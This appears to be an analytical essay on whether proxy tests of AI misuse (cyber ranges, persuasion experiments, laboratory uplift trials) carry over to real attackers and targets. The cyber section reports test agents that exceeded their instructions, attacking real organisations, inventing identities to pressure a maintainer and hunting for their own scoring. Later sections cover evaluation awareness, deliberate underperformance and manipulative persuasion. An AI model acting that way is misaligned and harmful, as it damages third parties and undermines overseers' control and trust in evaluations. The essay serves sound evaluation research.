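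National statistics don't show how often attempted break-ins succeed or how much AI helps attackers. ITPro reports that the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. These figures count only attacks that someone noticed and reported, so they usually leave out intruders who gave up quickly or were never detected. Calculating a success rate would require the number of attempts, and measuring uplift would also require knowing which attackers had used AI.

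### Agents that attacked real systems during tests

In the summer of 2026, AI models under test also attacked real organisations without anyone asking them to. In one of these incidents, AISI had given AI agents, models that can act on a computer by themselves, a capture-the-flag exercise on three connected simulated networks. According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the networks the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems that were off limits.

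AISI ran the exercise 122 times with several models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, none of which succeeded. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer noticed the code and refused to approve it.

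Models from other developers did break into real systems. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cyber evaluation. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

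These incidents answer one objection to the ranges, that a model might succeed only against networks built for it to attack. Hugging Face was a working company with its own defences. The attack also involved hundreds of agents exchanging information, and a range that tests one agent at a time would miss anything they gain from working together. A range score could therefore be too low for a developer with enough computing power to run that many agents.

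The failures at AISI illustrate the opposite bias. A range without real users has nobody who, like the maintainer, can become suspicious and refuse. The maintainer's refusal shows that a person can stop an attack at a point where a simulated network would have had no one to ask, though one refusal doesn't show how often people would notice.

#### Why these intrusions don't measure a criminal's chances

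The Hugging Face intrusion was not a realistic test of AI-assisted crime, because the agents had advantages that a criminal would struggle to obtain. A developer paid for the computing, and the agents did not have to plan around arrest. Evaluators also often remove safeguards before a cyber test, as AISI did with GPT-5.6 Sol. A criminal who uses a public model has to deal with those safeguards, and the company may notice and close the account.

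The agent's goal also differed from a real attacker's. An agent that is only searching for the answer to its test is finished once it finds it. A thief has to take something valuable and turn it into money without being traced, and a spy may have to remain undetected for months. An intrusion that counts as a success for the agent might be worthless to a thief or a spy.

On the other hand, a criminal can do things that these agents did not, such as study a target for weeks, bribe an employee or choose victims who are likely to pay. The accidental intrusions therefore don't give an upper or lower limit on a criminal's success.

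The breaches also do not provide a rate. The public learned of them because they happened, and Anthropic's count of three organisations leaves out the systems its models tried and failed to enter. AISI's figures are better because they include all 122 runs, ten of which (about 8%) involved unsanctioned actions. But that rate measures how often agents went beyond their instructions in one exercise. It is evidence about how well developers control their models, which is a different problem from misuse, where a person wants the harm.

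#### Safer tests and less realistic ones

AISI had given its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. After the incident, the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes the institute made before resuming most of its testing around the start of October. These changes include tighter controls on internet access and monitoring of evaluations while they run.

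The changes were clearly right, but they make the tests less like the conditions attackers work in. When AISI ran Zero Energy, the models had no internet access. They succeeded anyway, so the restriction didn't hide their ability on that range. If a future model fails a harder range, evaluators will have to ask whether it would also have failed with online information and tools. Scores from before and after the changes are also harder to compare.

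This is a milder form of the problem that prevents biologists from testing attacks. Cyber evaluators can still observe a complete attack, but only if they can keep it inside the range, which gets harder as models improve. A real-time monitor may also have to stop an agent just as it does something the evaluators wanted to measure.

### Models that recognise a test

SERE trainees know that their captivity will end, which is one reason their reactions are a poor guide to how real prisoners react. An AI model may likewise behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

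*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. A model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test example as more likely to be a test than a random example from real use. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect judgment gives 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Both models and people did better when the transcripts showed an agent carrying out a task, which is the format of a cyber range.

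These models date from 2025, and later ones may well be better at it. But a model that can answer the question when a researcher asks it might not raise the question unprompted or act on the answer.

Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the last of these in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, and found causal evidence that models take fewer of them when they reason about being tested than when they don't. The tests were about honesty, so they don't show that models hide their hacking skills, but they do show that awareness of being tested can change a result.

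On many cyber tests, the instructions tell the model that it is in a test. AISI's agents were told in their task that they were in a capture-the-flag exercise, and some still attacked real people. Being told this did not make those agents cautious. It might even have made them bolder, if they treated everything they could reach as part of the game, but the number of incidents isn't enough to establish that without a comparison group of agents given different instructions.

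When a model recognises a test, the direction of bias depends on what the evaluator wants to know. In a test of whether it would help a criminal, the model may refuse more often than it would in real use, which makes it look safer than it is. It may also be more willing to attack a network it believes is simulated, which makes it look more dangerous. In a test of what the model can do, the main worry is that it might deliberately perform below its ability.

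A model can fail a test on purpose, but it can't take over a network unless it has the ability. Evaluation awareness therefore casts more doubt on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy than on the two Astra models' successes. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no sign of holding back, and the simplest explanation is that it was less capable. Evaluators who want to rely on a failure could check whether the model held back by giving it a strong reason to succeed, or by training it on similar tasks and seeing whether its score suddenly jumps.

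Even a success needs checking, because a model can sometimes get the answer without doing the task. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were apparently looking for information about how their test was scored. If such a search turned up the right answer, an automatic scorer would record a pass, and only someone who read the logs would learn that the model had attacked a different network from the one in the test.

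## Paid volunteers in persuasion experiments

In a persuasion experiment, volunteers stand in for the people a propagandist or fraudster would try to influence, much as SERE trainees stood in for detainees. Persuasion researchers have much better data than the lawyers of 2002 had, because they compare randomly assigned groups and measure the outcome directly. Their experiments leave little doubt that AI models can persuade the volunteers, but it is much less clear how well the results apply to people who have not agreed to take part.

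### Opinions before and after a conversation

The typical participant belongs to an online panel and takes part for a fee. She rates her agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanges typed messages with an AI model instructed to change her mind, and then rates the statement again. A control group either skips the conversation or chats with a model about something unrelated. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. An effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points or that one person in five moved by 50.

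*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The average effect was 9.4 points. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. Telling models to supply facts and evidence made them considerably more persuasive, but it also made some of them less accurate. With that instruction, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

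The researchers also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to nine, roughly matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist might therefore be able to avoid a leading company's safeguards by using a freely available model instead.

### Debate champions and professional fundraisers

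A propagandist can already hire people to persuade others, so measuring uplift requires a comparison with human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI model.

In the first three experiments, the volunteers discussed one of ten British policy proposals for a median of 14 minutes. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

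| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They did not improve significantly. The AI lost its lead over them only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds.

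The AI's lead seems to depend on people reading a lot of text. Participants earned about £12 an hour, which gave them a reason to read replies of 294 words. People who get a reply that long from a stranger on their phone may have no such reason, so the lead is probably smaller outside the survey. The human persuaders in the experiment also couldn't paste in text or type while they waited for a reply. A campaign's staff could paste prepared answers, which is another reason to think the measured lead is too high.

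In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers raised it by 7p.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The estimate of the AI's lead is more precise, at 14.7p with a 95% interval from 11.3p to 18.1p.

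For someone planning misuse, the price of a conversation may matter more than this lead. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so ten minutes of their time cost about £23. Even at a tenth of that rate, a person would cost far more than a model that can hold a conversation for a few pence. Someone using such a model could make many more attempts, even if it were no more persuasive than a canvasser.

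### Why a donation is stronger evidence than an opinion

A participant can change her rating for free to please the researchers, but donating costs her money. A donation is also what a fundraiser, or a fraudster with a fake charity, wants, so an evaluator who measures donations doesn't have to assume that people will act on a changed opinion.

How much an AI changes people's opinions may be a poor guide to how much it changes their actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Of eight strategies, arguing from facts about the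 issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

The researchers found almost no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on actions across the 15 versions of the conversation in their first experiment. With so few versions, the estimate is rough, and by a standard calculation the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. They found no significant correlation in the second experiment either, so ranking models by how far they shift opinions is an unreliable guide to which would get people to act.

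One possible reason is that opinions moved mostly among participants who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. A test that measures only opinions could miss a model's ability to mobilise people who already agree, which someone trying to recruit for a violent demonstration would want.

The donations are also limited evidence, because participants were giving away part of a small bonus they had just received from the researchers. Most people would think harder before sending a stranger their savings, so the result probably overstates how often the same conversation would obtain a large sum. An experiment with £1 bonuses also can't measure the low success rate that could be enough for a fraudster who contacts thousands of people.

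### The limits of testing manipulation

Persuasion can be honest, and many of the conversations in these experiments may have left people better informed. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to measure manipulation, which is closer to misuse. They define it as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. In the study, Google DeepMind tested its own model, Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

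One group of participants talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false promises. A second group talked to a model with a hidden goal but no such instructions, and a third read one-sided information cards. The topics were public policy, investments and health supplements. Afterwards, participants could act on their choice, for example by giving up part of a bonus for a trial of a supplement.

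In the policy conversations, the model with manipulative instructions used at least one of the techniques in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other model. Yet the two were often equally effective at changing beliefs and behaviour. A safety test that counts only manipulative replies could therefore rate one model as much more dangerous even when both had the same effect on people.

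The results also varied by topic and country. The models had the clearest advantage over the cards on investments and the weakest on health, where the model without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing views less often than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards may have been unusually convincing because they looked like reviews from a focus group. Each topic's result compares the model with that topic's own set of cards, so it does not measure how persuasive the model was in absolute terms. In 22 of 24 comparisons, outcomes in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States, which is a reason not to apply a British result worldwide.

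Akbulut and colleagues write that inducing real harm in an experiment is indefensible. They invented the charities, investment funds and supplements, and stopped participants from leaving the browser window to look up the charities. Participants believed their choices had consequences, but nobody took a harmful supplement or lost savings. At the end, everyone watched a video explaining the deception and had to pass a quiz on it.

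These protections bias the result in both directions, and nobody knows which bias is larger. A participant can't search for a charity's name and discover that it doesn't exist, whereas the target of a real fraud can look it up or ask a friend. This inflates the measured effect. But a real fraudster can pretend to be the target's bank or daughter, keep up the contact for months and choose people who are lonely or confused. An ethics committee would rightly forbid all of this, and leaving it out lowers the estimate for the most vulnerable people.

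Lying about political facts may add less to a model's persuasiveness than expected. In one arm of their 2025 study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told a model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. In the later experiments against human experts, participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Both results are weak evidence about impersonation, where the lie is about who is speaking and why that person needs money.

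*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested a milder form of impersonation. A chatbot that claimed to be human was no more persuasive than one that admitted to being an AI. Both were strangers to the participants, so the result is not evidence about a chatbot posing as someone they trust.

The data from these experiments can themselves be dangerous. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train the model that picked persuasive replies. AISI, which supported the comparison with human experts, does not allow the release of most of its transcripts, partly because others could use them to train similar models. Outside researchers can check the statistics but can read only 24 example conversations.

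### Reaching people who are not paid to listen

In a survey experiment, nearly everyone in the treatment group has the conversation. Outside it, most people ignore the invitation:

$$\text{average effect on the target group} = \text{share who have the conversation} \times \text{effect on those who do}$$

Chen and colleagues measured how many people would talk to a chatbot about politics by placing an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered $1 to do so. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. If the conversation shifts support for a policy by five percentage points several weeks later, as in their survey experiment, the average effect on everyone who saw the advertisement is about 0.04 points. For a propagandist who has to find an audience, the survey result therefore overstates the average effect by a factor of about 100.

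Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. A company that controls a popular chatbot, or someone who secretly altered its instructions, would therefore not have to pay for an audience.

Without the $1 payment, Chen and colleagues spent $3.68 on advertising and computing for each conversation, or $74 for each person persuaded. Recruiting people from a survey panel was cheapest, at $48 per person persuaded. They estimated that persuading someone with an ordinary video advertisement costs $100, which makes the chatbot look cheaper.

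This conclusion depends on assuming that the chatbot would keep its whole survey effect in the real world, while the video would keep only 1%. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would remain, and 1% was the lowest answer. The median was 14%. With the median, the video would cost about $7 per person persuaded, roughly a tenth of the chatbot's $74, even if the chatbot kept its whole effect. The researchers acknowledge both assumptions, and that their paid panel seemed more willing to engage than the people they reached through Meta.

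#### What field experiments found

Political scientists have tested persuasion on voters who did not sign up for a study. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments on how campaign contact affected Americans' choice of candidate, and added nine new ones. The average effect was zero in both sets.

This is a reason not to treat a ten-point shift in a survey as a ten-point shift in an election, but it does not test the AI experiments' results in the field. The campaigns did not use conversational AI, and they tried to change people's choice of candidate, which party loyalty may make harder to shift than an opinion on a single policy. Field experiments on longer doorstep conversations have found lasting changes in political attitudes. Part of the gap between the survey results and the zero effect found for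 the campaigns may therefore come from the outcome measured rather than the artificial setting.

An average effect of zero can also hide people who are open to persuasion. Kalla and Broockman describe an organisation that used early field experiments to find such voters. In one state, this gained it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling and intuition. A patient propagandist with a cheap AI model could run the same kind of search, so the average effect may understate what they could achieve.

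### Time, competition and knowing it is a study

Most experiments measure opinions minutes after the conversation. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recontacted participants after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They found no effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations. The immediate result is therefore much too high to use for a claim about an election months away. This fading hardly matters for fraud, because the victim has to stay persuaded only until the money is sent.

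Some of this decay might come from debriefing, which the studies use as a safeguard. If researchers explain at the end that the model had instructions to persuade, participants may discount what it told them. A debriefing can't change ratings that participants have already given, but it could make later ratings too low to reflect the effect of real propaganda, which comes without one.

In most of these experiments, participants hear from only one side. Druckman's framework for generalising findings about persuasion includes competition as a feature of the setting, and in politics the other side usually responds. If both sides use equally persuasive models, much of the effect may cancel out. A single conversation in a survey therefore probably overestimates the effect of a public campaign. The bias is smaller for a fraudster who persuades the victim to keep the matter secret.

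Participants also know they are in a study. Some may give the answer they think the researchers want, while others may be more suspicious of a friendly message than they would be at home. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as politeness. This is convincing for the 1.9 points that remained, but politeness as well as forgetting could account for the 11 points that disappeared. The overall direction of this bias is unknown.

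Consent creates a similar problem, because people who would never agree to discuss politics with a stranger are missing from the sample. They may be harder to persuade, or just busier. In the fundraising experiment, the volunteers had signed up for a paid survey without any particular interest in the charity. People who answer a real appeal have chosen to, and if they are already sympathetic, the petition results suggest they would be easier to persuade to act.

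Lawful persuasion can be tested in the field. A charity could randomly assign its supporters to receive messages from an AI model or from its staff, then compare donations over the following year. The supporters would not be paid to read the messages, and they would be giving their own money rather than a £1 bonus. The test would still leave out the impersonation and isolation that make fraud work, and evidence on those has to come from real victims.

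## When a result from a proxy tester carries over

A charity could check a persuasion experiment against its own supporters' donations, but nobody could run such a check on fraud victims. Of the seven cases, only the vaccine trials had field checks good enough to show how far off the proxy's result was. In the others, an evaluator has to argue from the known differences between test and target, which usually supports a more limited claim than the one people wanted to make.

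| Case | Proxy | Main differences from the target | Direction of bias | Field check | Claim that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance training | Trainees for detainees | Trainees consent, know the course will end and have instructors who step in. | Harm too low | None | Few trainees leave the course for psychological reasons. |
| Imitation weapons programmes | Physicists and a government team for small states or terrorists | The teams had salaries and legal protection, and skipped steps such as obtaining dangerous material. | Too easy for terrorists overall, though the nuclear design task was harder than they would need | Rough: one cult's record | A trained team can probably design a nuclear weapon from open sources. A government team can build a small biological plant from commercial equipment. |
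| Vaccine trials that infect volunteers | Volunteers for people at risk | Dose, previous exposure and the definition of a case | Efficacy too low for typhoid; too high for cholera where the disease is constantly present | Yes, in large field trials | The typhoid vaccine prevents at least half of cases. The cholera vaccine protects travellers for about three months. |
| Written attack plans | Students, contractors and researchers for attackers | Little time, no real motive, and nobody carries out the plan | Unclear | None | Contractors with Claude Opus 4 wrote higher-scoring plans than contractors with only the internet. |
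| Laboratory trials | Novices for attackers | A free laboratory, harmless tasks, 156 hours and no outside help | Unclear | None | Models of mid-2025 probably raised novices' completion rate by no more than about seven percentage points. |
| Simulated networks | A test network for real companies | No defenders, a head start, and no human operator | Too high for a well-defended company; too low for a skilled group using a model | Partial: real break-ins, but no count of attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra can take over one hardened network that nobody is defending. |
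| Persuasion experiments | Paid volunteers for targets of propaganda or fraud | Payment, consent, one side only and a single conversation | Too high for mass campaigns; unclear for fraud | Only for human campaigners | In typed conversations, AI models persuade paid volunteers better than skilled people do. |

Which way a test errs depends on the target as well as the test, as the comparison of a bank with a neglected small firm showed for simulated networks. The evaluator therefore has to name the people and places the claim is about before judging the direction of the error, because asking whether the test is "realistic" can't settle it.

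### Which differences matter

Using results from volunteers to draw conclusions about attackers is an argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form: two things are alike in some known respects, one has a further feature, and so the other has that feature too, or one like it. In 1785, for example, the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

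A proxy can resemble the real case in many ways and still lack whatever produces the result. John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance adds some probability to the conclusion unless we know it to be irrelevant. The resistance-training record seems to be respectable evidence by that standard, since the trainees and Abu Zubaydah were healthy adults who went through several of the same techniques, but those similarities may not include the one that matters.

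The philosopher Mary Hesse arranged analogies in two columns, one for the familiar case and one for the case in question. Each row compares the two cases in one respect. The features within a column also depend on one another, and some cause others. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Hesse held that these causal relations give each column its cohesion. Reid's rows match well, but he had no evidence that turning on an axis or having a moon makes a planet able to support life.

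In the column for resistance training, trainees know that the course will end, instructors have to prevent helplessness, and few trainees leave in distress. If the first two help to cause the third, a prisoner who believes his treatment will last for life lacks two of the trainees' protections. Similarities in other rows can't make up for that. A difference in the colour of the cell walls would hardly matter, because it is unlikely to affect distress.

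Paul Bartha, another philosopher, turned this idea into two requirements. The known similarities must be clearly connected to the outcome in the familiar case, and there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the other case. A difference is serious if it breaks the connection.

The vaccine trials show why how a difference affects the result matters more than the difference itself. Volunteers in both the typhoid and cholera trials differed from people in affected countries because they had never had the disease. A checklist of differences would have treated the two trials alike, but this difference probably prevented only the live cholera vaccine's result from carrying over.

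The proxy also has features that the target may or may not share. Mary Hesse called these the neutral analogy, and studies of misuse have many of them. For example, evaluators can measure their volunteers' patience and practice with AI models, but they rarely know how patient or practiced attackers are. A report that lists only the known differences therefore understates the uncertainty.

A weak analogy can be a good reason to investigate. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound made the tails of mice curve into an S shape, an effect that only morphine had produced before. He guessed that the compound might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and eventually on people confirmed it. The tail effect was a good enough reason to run those tests, but not to prescribe the drug. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*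 similarly recommends separating preliminary screening signals from confirmed findings of risk.

### The extrapolator's circle

Bartha's requirements assume that the evaluator knows something about causes in the target. To justify applying a proxy's result to the target, an evaluator has to know that the two are alike in the ways that matter, but anyone who knew the target that well might not need the proxy. The philosopher Daniel Steel called this problem the "extrapolator's circle".

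In the invented museum trial, engineering students took the place of burglars. To show that the students' uplift applies to burglars, the museum would need to know how burglars use an AI model and where they get stuck. If it had watched enough burglars to know this, it could have measured their uplift directly.

Steel proposes using partial knowledge. An evaluator traces the steps that lead to the outcome in the proxy, then compares only the steps at which the target is most likely to differ. Checking one step can be much easier than measuring the whole outcome. For example, the World Health Organization's advisers could rely on evidence that typhoid vaccines of the same type as a new one produced antibodies in infants, without waiting for a field trial of the new vaccine.

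For some steps of misuse, an AI company could compare the questions trial participants asked with those of a user whose account it closed for attempted misuse. If both got stuck on the same problem, the trial's result for that step would be more likely to carry over to real misuse. The comparison would still leave out people the company never caught, who may be more careful or more skilled.

Past agreement between a proxy and its target is weaker evidence than it seems. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, examine a newer kind of proxy, language models that replace people in behavioural experiments. Researchers often check that a model's answers resemble people's in one setting, then use the model in a related setting where they have no human data. Hullman and colleagues argue that such a check can't rule out systematic errors in the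 new setting.

In a comparison with 156 published experiments, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A single model with both rates would produce a significant result about equally often whether or not people had shown the effect, so its positive results would be almost worthless as evidence.

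A field check has to include cases where the effect being tested for was absent in the target setting. Suppose an evaluator validates an uplift test on ten harmless projects in which AI models are known to help, and the test detects uplift in all ten. A test that always detects uplift would give the same result, so the evaluator also needs projects in which AI gives no help.

Hullman and colleagues prefer statistical calibration, which uses some data from real people to correct the model's errors. Suppose a model predicts an average rating of 60 for 10,000 simulated people. For 500 real people who answered the same questions, its predictions are eight points too high on average, so the corrected estimate is 52. The correction requires a sample from the population that the claim is about. A vaccine researcher or a charity that studies its own donors can get such a sample, but there is usually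 none for attackers.

### Reweighting the participants

Sometimes the people in a trial differ from the target population only in their proportions. If a trial includes enough people of each relevant type, an evaluator can give more weight to the types that are common in the target. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when this is legitimate. Their simplest formula is

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

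where *x* is the treatment, *y* the outcome and *z* the type of person. The expression *do(x)* means that the experimenter assigns the treatment, and the star marks the target population. The formula takes the result for each type from the trial and the share of each type from the target population. It works in the same way for average gains.

Suppose 80% of a trial's participants give up easily and gain one point from an AI model, while the persistent 20% gain ten points. The trial's average gain is

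$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 10 = 2.8$$

If 90% of attackers are persistent, their average gain is

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.1$$

Reporting only the average of 2.8 would hide most of the danger, even though the trial produced the data needed to see it. If the share of attackers who are persistent is unknown, the evaluator can still give a range. A share between 30% and 90% implies an average gain between 3.7 and 9.1 points.

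The larger estimate is less precise because it depends mostly on a few people. Suppose the trial has 75 people with the model and 75 without, and scores within each type have a standard deviation of five points. Nine tenths of the weight in the estimate for attackers falls on 30 persistent volunteers. The 95% intervals are then about 2.8 ± 1.6 points for the participants and 9.1 ± 3.2 points for attackers.

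#### When the formula gives the wrong answer

The calculation assumes that a persistent attacker gains as much as a persistent volunteer. Reweighting can't test this causal assumption. If persistent attackers are afraid to ask a company's chatbot for help, they might gain three points instead of ten. The average gain for attackers would then be 2.8 points, the same as in the trial.

The evaluator also has to sort people by the feature that changes the effect, because sorting by a feature that is only correlated with it may give a wrong estimate. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a treatment whose effect depends on age, tested in Los Angeles for use in New York. In their example, the researchers did not record age and sorted people by language skill instead. If New Yorkers are the same age as people in Los Angeles but learn the language earlier, the effect is the same in both cities. Reweighting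 the Los Angeles result by language skill would then make a correct estimate wrong.

An evaluator could make this mistake by using education as a sign of persistence. Most volunteers without a degree might give up early, while attackers without one might have spent years on their plans. Giving those volunteers more weight would then make the estimate worse.

Evaluators should also measure persistence before they give testers the model. If the model encourages testers to keep trying, the hours they spend on the trial are partly an effect of the model, and the simple formula no longer applies. Pearl and Bareinboim derive a different formula for some such cases, but it needs more data from the target population.

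#### When no participant resembles the target

Now suppose that none of the volunteers is persistent and everyone gains one point. If persistent people gain an unknown amount *g*, the average for attackers is

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times g$$

The trial does not measure *g*. If *g* is zero, the average is 0.1, and if *g* is ten, the average is 9.1. Recruiting a thousand more volunteers who give up easily would make the one-point figure very precise but would not narrow this range.

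In several of the cases, the sample left out a whole group of people, so reweighting could not represent them. All trainees on the resistance course had consented and knew it would end, so the lawyers could not have given extra weight to trainees who lacked those protections. The Oxford typhoid trial included no infants. Active Site's laboratory trial excluded anyone with more than a little laboratory practice, so its data can't produce an estimate for trained biologists. Persuasion researchers can adjust for age or political views, but people who would never join a survey panel are missing from every age and political group.

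Pearl and Bareinboim also draw diagrams that mark each mechanism that may differ between two populations. The researcher assumes that any unmarked mechanism is the same in both. If every mechanism is marked, the trial provides no information about the target. An accurate diagram for attackers would have many marks, but not necessarily one on every mechanism. A chemical reaction or a piece of software behaves the same way whoever uses it, so a test of whether a model's technical advice is correct carries over better than a test of whether people follow that advice.

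### When failure in a test sets a limit

An evaluator may know the direction of the differences between the test and the target without knowing their size. If every difference makes success easier in the test, the success rate there is an upper limit on the success rate in the target. A low success rate in the test then means that success in the target is also unlikely.

McCaslin and colleagues use this reasoning in an example of good reporting. A hypothetical developer gives its model multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems, on which novices score 60%. Answering such questions is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so if the model scores below 60%, that is strong evidence that it lacks a dangerous level of ability. If it scores above 60%, that is only minor evidence that it has that ability, and more tests are needed.

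Conversely, if every difference between the test and the real world makes success harder in the test, success there sets a lower limit on real-world success. The rate of harm among military trainees was a lower limit of this kind, but the government lawyers needed an upper limit.

#### The rule of three

Even a test with no successes leaves room for some. If each of *n* independent attempts has the same chance of success *p*, the chance that all of them fail is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest *p* that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

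$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 150 tries all fail, the success rate could still be as high as 2%, according to what statisticians call the rule of three. At that rate, about 20 of 1,000 people with similar abilities would succeed in a real attempt under the same conditions. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 participants, all of whom would have to fail.

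If nobody succeeds with the model, the upper limit on the success rate also limits the uplift in percentage points, because the control group's true rate can't be below zero. It doesn't limit the ratio between the two rates. If a model raised the chance of success from 0.0001% to 0.1%, an attack would be a thousand times as likely to succeed, but 150 people with the model would probably all still fail.

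The rule also assumes that attempts fail independently. In preliminary guidance on uplift studies, McCaslin and colleagues warn that participants in a laboratory may share equipment, so one person's mistake can spoil another's samples. If a contaminated machine ruined all 150 attempts, the trial would provide little more evidence than a single attempt.

#### How the argument fares in the seven cases

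In Active Site's trial, four of 77 people with AI models finished the three core tasks, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11.5%. This limit is higher than the rule of three would give, because that rule assumes no successes. The free laboratory made the work easier and the short hours made it harder, so 11.5% isn't an upper limit for attackers.

In Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, every plan had a critical failure. If ten people had Claude Opus 4, the true rate of plans without such a failure could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Participants had only two days, so this upper bound doesn't apply to a group with six months.

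The argument works better for simulated networks, if the claim is narrow. In The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step cyber range, the model started with access to the network and faced no defenders, so a model that always failed there would probably also fail to take over a similar company by itself, unless it had held back on purpose. Such a failure sets no limit on what a skilled group can do with the model's help, as the 2025 espionage campaign showed.

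One neglected difference can invalidate the argument, as the cholera vaccine shows. The vaccine had 90% efficacy in American trials that deliberately infected volunteers, but an earlier version showed no efficacy in Jakarta, probably because of differences in previous exposure. Someone who overlooked previous exposure might have taken 90% as a minimum, reasoning that deliberate infection is a harsher test than daily life.

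The Oxford typhoid trial's main estimate turned out to be cautious, although it had biases in both directions. Without the field trials, an evaluator would have needed some idea of the size of each bias, not just the number in each direction.

### Criteria for a safe substitute task

Evaluators also use substitute tasks, such as making a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring how similar the substitute task is to the dangerous one. Their example describes each task with 18 numbers for features such as complexity, required knowledge and tools, and ease of detection. A formula combines the numbers into a similarity index. Researchers would then study many pairs of tasks to learn how the index relates to the chance that results on one task predict uplift on the other.

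In their worked example, Vaccaro and colleagues compare a harmless task, writing a laboratory protocol for a harmless protein, with the target task, planning how to acquire materials with dangerous uses. The similarity between the two is 0.78. Using illustrative values for the unknown parameters, they put the chance that the harmless task is a valid substitute at 88%.

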